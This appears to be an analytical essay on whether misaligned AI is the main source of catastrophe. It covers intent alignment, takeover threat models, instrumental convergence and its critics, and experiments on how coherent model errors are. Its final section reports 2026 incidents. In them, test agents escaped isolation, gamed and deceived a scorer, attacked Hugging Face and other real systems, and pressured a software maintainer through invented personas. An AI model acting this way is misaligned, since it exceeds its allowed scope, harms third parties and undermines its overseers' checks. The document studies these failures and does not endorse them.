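# Is AI that serves no one's intentions the main source of AI catastrophe?

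## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people have for them. Many who work on it fear an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They disagree about how AI might cause one. Some think the worst outcomes will come from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that no person intended. On this view, terrorists, would-be dictators and reckless companies are lesser dangers. The most urgent job is to make AI try to do what its operators want, and the question of what it would be morally right for AI to do can wait.

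Calling misaligned AI the "main" source of catastrophe could mean that it is the most likely cause, that it would cause the worst catastrophes, or that it is the best problem to work on. Any of these can be true without the others. Testing the claim therefore requires choosing one meaning of "main" and defining misalignment narrowly enough that it doesn't cover every way AI could go wrong.

### Intent alignment

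The definition behind the claim comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In April 2018 he wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He has since settled on the name "intent alignment", which he used when he restated the definition on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021).

His analogy is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant can still misread an instruction, or miss a bad side effect because they don't know enough about the world or H. They could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about H would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned, because alignment in this sense is about motive, not knowledge or skill.

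Whether A is aligned depends on how one reads "what H wants". Suppose A goes to the store to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still trying to do whatever H wants, and for Christiano this is enough to make A aligned. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. The *de re* reading compares the particular thing A pursues with the particular thing H wants, and A fails that test because it pursues apples and H wants oranges. An aligned A would also handle its uncertainty as H would wish. Before asking H which fruit to buy, it would weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying H would find the question.

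Christiano granted that one could defend a broader definition of alignment. He liked it less because it includes many subproblems that he thought "much less urgent" and likely to need quite different techniques. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied with a fuller version of this argument. He split the task into giving AI the right motivation and making it competent, and argued that the major, urgent difficulty is motivation, because a system that tries to help may well make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy both deny that the urgent problems match the motivation problems so closely. Christiano soon wrote in the same discussion that a definition is a bad tool for steering research priorities, and that he should not have offered urgency as a reason for his. He still thought that motivation contains the most urgent part of the problem,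 but he did not think it obvious that alignment is a higher priority than the problems he had left out.

Christiano said from the start that two words in the definition, "trying" and "wants", are imprecise. What an AI is trying to do may differ from the objective its developers trained it on, just as few humans aim for reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. Christiano later said that by "wants" he meant some hard-to-define idealisation and not a narrow, everyday preference. The imprecision of "wants" matters more for the claim about catastrophe. If "what H wants" means what H would want after long and well-informed reflection, then an AI that helps H commit an atrocity may be failing H, and the atrocity counts as a case of misalignment. It does not count as one if the phrase means what H actually wants today, because the AI is then doing what H wants.

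Published definitions of misalignment switch between human values and human intentions as the standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), first describes misalignment as the pursuit of outcomes that conflict with human values, and some pages later as the pursuit of goals that differ from human intentions. An AI that faithfully runs a dictator's secret police is misaligned under the first definition but aligned under the second. Some writers use "alignment" even more broadly, to cover everything it takes for advanced AI to produce good outcomes in the world. That makes every AI catastrophe an alignment failure, so the claim is true by definition and doesn't help identify where catastrophes come from. For the claim to be informative, "alignment" has to mean that an AI does what its principal, the person or body it is there to serve, actually wants.

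The claim also requires more than a mismatch with one principal, because an AI is always aligned or misaligned with somebody in particular. An AI that betrays its user because its developer secretly trained it to obey the developer is misaligned with the user but aligned with the developer. A person intended that betrayal, so a catastrophe it caused would count against the claim.

### The rival sources

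Five other sources of catastrophe compete with AI that nobody wanted to behave as it does.

- Malice: someone uses AI that works as they wish in order to do mass harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon.
- Seizure of power: one person or a small group uses AI that obeys them to gain lasting control over everyone else.
- Honest error: a well-meaning operator, or an AI sincerely trying to help one, does something ruinous by mistake.
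- Competition and structure: many actors, each responding to the incentives in front of them, arrive together at a disaster that none of them chose.
- Wrong values faithfully served: AI does what people truly want, and what they want is a grave wrong.

Other authors categorize the risks differently. Grey and Segerie sort them by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and count the concentration of power and the lock-in of present values as systemic. They treat races between developers, accidents and corporate indifference as amplifiers that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many such schemes, one of which (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) comes close to the list above. Chin calls authors' choice of categories "fairly subjective". The list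 above separates seizures of power from competition because somebody intends the seizures, and it separates wrong values from malice because people acting on wrong values may believe that they are doing good.

Service to wrong values is the easiest of the five to leave out of a taxonomy, because nothing malfunctions and nobody involved has to be malicious. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it "far from obvious" that developers should align AI with human preferences, and they point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists.

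Christiano recognizes that problems remain outside his definition. In *AI alignment landscape* (2019), he divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI. Honest error would fall mostly under competence, and the remaining four sources under coping with impacts.

These sources of catastrophe can overlap, however. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on what would remain to be done after alignment was solved, gives the example of developers who fail to implement the solution properly because careful firms that slow down risk losing ground to careless ones. Competition would then have produced a misaligned AI. Grey and Segerie likewise expect most real risks to combine several causes, as when misuse corrupts a training process or commercial pressure rushes a deployment. Some critics reject the distinction between accident and misuse in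 cases where developers knowingly take the risk. How we classify such mixed cases can determine which source of danger ranks as the largest.

### The premises, and three meanings of "dominant"

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Misaligned AI accounts for most of the danger of catastrophe from AI.
2. Work on preventing misalignment is more urgent than work on the other sources.
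3. Questions about what is morally right can therefore wait.

The step from the size of the danger to the urgency of the work is weaker than it looks, because a source of risk can be dominant in three ways. It can be the likeliest to cause a catastrophe. It can carry the largest expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Or it can be the place where a little more effort does the most good. A simple formula connects them:

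$$\text{value of added work} = p \times L \times r$$

Here *p* is the probability that the source causes a catastrophe, *L* is the fraction of humanity's potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and *r* is the share of the risk that a given amount of added work, such as one more research team for a year, would remove. An invented example shows how the rankings can differ. The expected loss and the value of added work are in percentage points of humanity's potential.

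| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Loss if it happens | 100% | 60% |
| Expected loss | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of the risk that added work removes | 10% | 2% |
| Value of added work | 0.40 | 0.096 |

B is twice as likely as A and has the larger expected loss. But a new team should work on A, where it would prevent about four times as much expected loss, and switch to B only if it could remove more than about 8.3% of B's risk. A would also be the worse disaster if it happened, since everything would be lost. Two people could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about which source is "the worst".

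So someone can reject the premise about the size of the danger and keep the one about where to work, or the reverse. The quantity *r* matters a great deal here and is the hardest of the three to estimate. It depends on how tractable the problem is and how neglected it is, meaning how little effort it receives relative to its size. Calling a problem more urgent doesn't settle where to work either. Christiano once explained that he could call one problem more urgent than another, meaning that it deserved perhaps ten researchers for each one on the other, and still allow that the next researcher might do more good on the less urgent problem.

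Christiano's own estimates fit the claim less well than one might expect. He told Filan that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he put the loss close to 100%. If every failure were that bad, *L* would be near 1 and the implied probability of failure would also be roughly 10% to 20%. He gave these figures as guesses in conversation and did not derive them. He added that such a loss makes misalignment one of the worst problems, but still a minority of the total loss he expects.

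That total includes shortfalls that have nothing to do with AI, so the remark does not contradict the claim outright. But the AI part is hard to separate from the rest. Christiano expects AI to speed up history so much that centuries of change happen in a few years. If a nuclear war broke out in that period, observers might blame AI for it. To the AI systems running most of that civilisation, the war would be one coordination failure among many, after what amounted to generations of change. He compared the question to whether nuclear war counts as a risk of the industrial revolution. Counting such a war as an AI catastrophe lowers misalignment's share of the AI danger, even though the risk of misalignment stays the same.

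The word "most" raises a similar difficulty, because it can mean more than half of the danger or only more than any single rival. Against five rivals, misalignment could lead with a quarter of the total, and it might lose that lead if someone merged malice and seizures of power into one category of deliberate harm. Chin's own list of six catastrophic risks separates weapons of mass destruction from cyberattack, and sudden loss of control over AI from gradual loss of control. We can learn little about where the danger lies by counting the entries on such a list. The claim that misalignment accounts for more than half of the danger at least doesn't depend on how finely the rivals are divided, which is a reason to hold defenders of the view to it.

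The threshold for a catastrophe also matters. Chin's examples start at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would meet Chin's threshold but fall far below theirs. Measured by *L*, the fraction of humanity's potential destroyed, it might score close to zero if civilisation recovered. So the measure that best suits the claim gives little weight to terrible harm that humanity could survive, and much of what malicious people could do with AI may be of that kind. *L* can still be the right measure for a claim about the worst outcomes, but a verdict based on it can't simply be applied to the question of what will kill the most people in the next ten years.

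### Can moral questions wait?

Postponing the moral questions requires more than ranking alignment work highly. People must also remain free and able to take those questions up later, and Christiano gave Filan a reason to doubt that they will. Among the dangers of the transition to AI other than misalignment, he is most scared of damage to the process by which humanity works out what it wants and how people should live together. AI systems will do much of the thinking and will change how humans talk to one another. He argued that a society gets few attempts at this process, because one that has taken a bad path will be content with where it ended up, and there is nobody outside it to call for another try. If he learned that a world with AI and a world without it would end up with different views of what is good, he would be frightened even without knowing which view was right.

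Shah has offered the most direct defence of solving alignment first and leaving the moral questions for later. He thinks a well-motivated AI would probably realise without much difficulty that it should help people understand their values, and that it should take no irreversible, high-impact action until they do. If he is right, people would have the AI's help with the moral questions. This defence assumes that the AI's operators want that help. Shah wrote that he is very pessimistic that an AI would take up such questions on its own if its operators saw no need to work through them.

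## How could AI that nobody wanted to behave as it does cause the worst outcomes?

The people who most fear misaligned AI expect a catastrophe to happen in four steps. First, training gives an AI an aim that its developers did not intend. Second, the AI plans well enough to see that it could pursue this aim better with more power and without human correction. Third, it becomes capable enough to take control from people. Fourth, people cannot regain control.

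### From a flawed aim to lasting control

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing aims directly into them. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they let the system attempt a task, score each attempt with a numerical reward, and adjust the system to score higher next time. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways this can produce an unwanted aim.

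Reward misspecification occurs when developers reward a proxy for what they want. A team that wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles that kept earning points. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is sound but fits more than one aim. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, but kept collecting them where there were no monsters. During training, a system that pursued shields as an end in itself would have behaved much like one that pursued them for safety, so both would have earned similar rewards.

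Those systems could do no harm outside their games. The reason to worry about more capable ones is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a leading account of it in 2012. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing power, and it can't prove any once people switch it off. An AI with a different goal has the same reasons to get money and stay running. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that served its goal, and destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more decimals. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself give such an AI better goals.

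Such an AI might also hide what it wants. If it expects developers to retrain it when they notice a problem, it has reason to behave well until they deploy it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith adds that it might keep behaving well long after deployment, until an open bid for power was worth the risk.

Bales and colleagues see three ways in which AI could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. It could be far better than people at developing weapons, trading stocks or spreading misinformation. There could be a great many AI systems, because copying software is cheap. And people might simply hand power over, for example by letting AI run an army's drones. Carlsmith thinks AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and could pay, persuade or blackmail people into helping it.

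Reversing such a takeover could be very hard. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has made so many backup copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might try to share power with it instead. But an AI with long-term goals would still have reason to keep gaining power, so the arrangement might not last.

### Carlsmith's six premises

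Carlsmith turned this account into an argument with six premises and put a probability on each. The argument concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table is for what happens by 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true.

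| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
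| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises.

Because the probabilities multiply, doubling any one doubles the total. Someone who puts the difficulty of alignment at 80% instead of 40% gets 10.3%, and someone who puts it at 10% gets 1.3%. Raising both 40% figures to 60% gives 11.6%, while treating the last premise as certain adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who is now sure that such AI will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

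The two 40% figures therefore deserve the most attention. On alignment, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build AI that would never seek power in unintended ways. But his premise concerns only how AI behaves in the situations it meets, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control. Product recalls, new laws or bans might follow the first disasters and prevent worse ones. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales finds that AI would need to be extremely powerful to bring about the most radical forms of disempowerment, and he calls the case for expecting AI to gain that much power speculative.

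Carlsmith warned that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can mislead. People may not fully imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. Adding premises also tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. He got about 5% again with only three premises, but did not think this was much of a check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

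Even a precise version of this estimate would not show that misaligned AI accounts for most of the danger, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which misaligned AI does not seek power and catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people. A 5% risk would be more than half of the total if the other sources added up to 3%, but a third of it if they added up to 10%.

### What sets this danger apart

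Proponents single out misaligned AI partly because it could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The danger from terrorists depends on how many people want to do mass harm, but even a decent developer can accidentally train an AI to have a flawed aim. Bales and colleagues note that if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee before deployment, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to prevent it.

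The danger also doesn't depend on the developer's goals. A dictator who built a misaligned AI to secure his rule would face the same threat as a charity that built one to cure diseases, since neither could rely on the AI to carry out their plans.

People could still be at fault. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to deploy AI despite the risk that it will seek power, and others to feel pressure to follow. Part of his 5% estimate therefore reflects competition as well as misalignment, and a responsible developer in a less competitive world might run a much smaller risk.

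Carlsmith also contrasts the damage that misaligned AI could do with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up, as a capable AI that wanted to stay in control would. People usually make technology safer by learning from its failures, and this works much less well if the failed system resists correction. This is the best reason to think that misaligned AI would cause the worst catastrophes as well as the most likely ones. But it also applies to human takeover, because a dictator with obedient AI would be a capable adversary of everyone who tried to remove him.

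### Would extreme power serve most goals?

Everyone in this debate accepts that some money or influence helps with many goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, denies that this supports the frightening conclusion. He asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that on the usual probabilistic account the answer must always involve a comparison with some other action:

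$$X \text{ rather than } Y \text{ promotes } G \iff P(G \mid X) > P(G \mid Y)$$

Acquiring extreme amounts of resources may promote an AI's goal compared with acquiring none, but Sharadin argues that it does not generally do so compared with acquiring a moderate amount. Similarly, suppose an applicant will get a job if he writes to the department chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president. Writing to the chair promotes his goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. Seizing power also has drawbacks, and if they outweigh the benefits, an AI has no reason to attempt it.

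Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that disempowering humanity would bring a sufficiently superior AI very large benefits with little downside. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure. An open-ended goal has no limit in time or space, so extreme power would serve it better than moderate power. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with such goals. Sharadin's side could answer that an AI might find more direct means to its goal than gathering power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it could use both, much as people who know that water matters most for survival still look after their health in other ways.

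Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply works much better for open-ended goals than for closed-ended ones. An AI that has a 99% chance of reaching a modest goal by cooperating would gain from a takeover only if that gave it an even better chance. An AI whose goal is to get as much of something as possible could always gain more than cooperation gives it. Sharadin's objection therefore considerably narrows the range of dangerous AI, and the remaining danger depends on what kind of goals developers build in or training produces. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that AI with closed-ended goals may pose a smaller risk of takeover.

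### Would AI pursue power at any cost?

Even if extreme power would help an AI, the AI might not be willing to do what is needed to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He accuses defenders of instrumental convergence of confusing what is useful to an agent with what the agent will do. To predict a catastrophe, they must show that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

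Showing that developers will probably make some mistakes in training does not show that those mistakes would lead to catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks that a dangerous AI would need a much more severe flaw, such as giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valuing some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighed everything else. He finds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation is nearly that severe, and that many examples depend on very simple systems.

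He also doubts that advanced AI would take a badly phrased instruction literally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, deliberately choosing a model that was far from the best. It refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

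This shows that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system trained to achieve something will act. Thorstad himself grants that an AI hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. What AI agents have done, including in the security incidents of 2026, is better evidence than a chatbot's description of what it would do.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues did so in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which models an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of possible goals from there:

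$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, which gives each state a value, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. *V\** is the total reward the best policy would collect from the agent's current state, *s*, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present.

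Suppose an agent can enter a room with several states to move between, or a shutdown state it can never leave. The room offers everything that shutdown offers and more. Turner and colleagues proved that, in such cases, the larger set of options gives at least as much power under most reward functions, and that moving towards it is usually the best choice. They define "most" by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards between states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each choice. Only one state is shutdown, so few of the swaps put the highest reward there. The researchers also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

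Thorstad objects that this conjecture does not follow from the theorem, because an agent can avoid shutdown or keep its options open without disempowering humanity. He also shows how easily the result changes. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

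An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would make it do something else. Bales and colleagues report a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that people's intentions and training methods will constrain an AI's goals, so those goals may be nothing like a random draw from all possible goals.

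It follows that the theorem cannot tell us how likely dangerous goals are. That depends on what training actually produces.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its goals. He considers the claim more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, good behaviour in weak systems is only limited evidence that very strong ones will behave well.

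The idea that AI would resist correction has critics. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it need not be failing to pursue its goals effectively. This undermines the claim that any rational AI must protect its goals. But an AI that judges every plan by its current goal could still prefer plans in which nobody changes that goal, even if rationality doesn't require it.

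### Would AI pursue any aim consistently?

All of this assumes that an AI has something like a stable goal. It might instead have learned many competing rules of thumb in training, with different situations activating different ones. Some reinforcement learning makes an AI more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards, which need not produce a system that maximises any one thing. Such an AI might seek power only in some situations.

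Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training of this kind can still produce a system that plans, and that any AI able to do all human intellectual work would surely need to plan. A system that plans can recognise that power is useful. Even without planning, training selects heuristics that work, and seeking power may be one of them. They add that human decisions also rest partly on heuristics, yet many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. They also cite Turner's theorem, but that part of their reply is weak if Thorstad's criticisms are correct.

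Recent experiments give the objection more force. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran models on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, and a model whose answers scatter at random around the right one has only variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

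The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer may explain only part of the pattern. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that seeks the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

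Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, more of the danger comes from mistakes and less from misalignment.

The experiments only partly support this conclusion. The tasks had correct answers or clear targets, and the researchers believe the rewards used to train the models on them were not seriously flawed. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. This is the boat-race problem in a more capable system, so the paper recommends more work on it. The experiments also used models from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

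*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a related pattern in agents that use software tools over many steps. Agents from 11 families of frontier models sometimes failed at tasks they could do, because random variation led them away from the sequence of steps that successful attempts shared. The drift built up gradually rather than coming from a single early mistake. Taking over the world would be a very long task, so this kind of unreliability offers some protection. That protection may not last, because developers want agents that finish long tasks. The paper proposes monitoring agents and intervening when they drift, but this could also keep an agent with a harmful goal on course.

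Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have another argument that does not depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose we learned that superintelligent aliens were about to arrive, with the power to enslave or destroy us, and we had no sound way to predict what they wanted. We would be alarmed even without an argument that they must seek power. People need very specific conditions to flourish, so most of the goals that a powerful agent might have would be bad for us. This is a good reason not to build powerful AI whose aims we don't understand. But it doesn't establish how likely catastrophe is, and it relies on the same assumption as Turner's theorem, that the goals of AI resemble a random draw from all possible goals. Developers choose an AI's training data and rewards and can test the result, which nobody could do with the aliens.

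## What have incidents so far shown about unintended behaviour and deliberate misuse?

In July 2026, tests of this kind led to attacks on real organisations. In the largest case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and about 700 AI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. In other incidents, people have deliberately used AI to spy, steal and defraud. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they give some idea of how one could happen.

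### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

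Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The instructions ruled out other routes. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

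The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 in helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. Other evidence suggests that the agents knew they were doing something unwanted. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing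 it." A few held back, including one that declined to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account. In all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

This is much closer to the feared chain of events than a boat going in circles for points. The agents pursued a passing score rather than the skill it was supposed to measure. Many also sought access and tools that might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts. They kept at it for days and divided the work among hundreds of copies, which is more coherent than one would expect from the experiments of Hägele and colleagues. Still, the campaign was based on a mistake about the scorer.

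Other details fit the takeover story less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. This doesn't refute the idea that AI will usually try to stay running, since an agent can sacrifice itself for a goal, but these agents did not put their own survival above everything else. They also aimed their deception mainly at the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, and all of these fakes appear to have been small tests of a method for fooling it. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people.

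These findings have serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. Those two questions matter most for judging the risk of catastrophe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both.

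OpenAI blames the incident partly on its models and partly on its staff. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own account, describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much an alignment failure as a security failure, and traced the behaviour back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Better security might have prevented the attack without changing what the agents were trying to do.

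### Breaches during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and the outside firm running the tests had misunderstood each other.

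The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on each time. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
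- An internal research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

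In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day, and that some attempts to hack outside systems had succeeded.

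One in 23,500 and one in 12 are very different rates, but neither measures how often ordinary users will meet such behaviour. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of the models, and both had asked the models to hack something. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. Its runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

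### Whose failure were these incidents?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise attributes the breaches to badly configured tests.

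Anthropic has an interest in this reading, but it is plausible for much of what happened. A model that attacks a real company because its developer has told it that everything it can reach is simulated resembles Christiano's assistant, who means well but buys the wrong fruit. On that view, the research model made an honest mistake and corrected it, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. The four runs by Opus 4.7 are harder to excuse, because once the model knew that the company was real, it had good reason to doubt that anyone wanted the attack to continue.

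The incidents AISI found are harder to classify. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with safety training would need that instruction. But agents also went beyond the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

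In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes AISI's cases as "genie behavior". The term fits, since a genie in a story grants a wish by means the wisher would never have accepted. In all of these incidents, the agents started from a task that people had given them but went about it in a way nobody wanted. This is weaker evidence than an AI with an alien goal of its own would be, but the difference may matter less than it seems, because an AI that will do nearly anything to complete its task can be dangerous even when the task is innocent.

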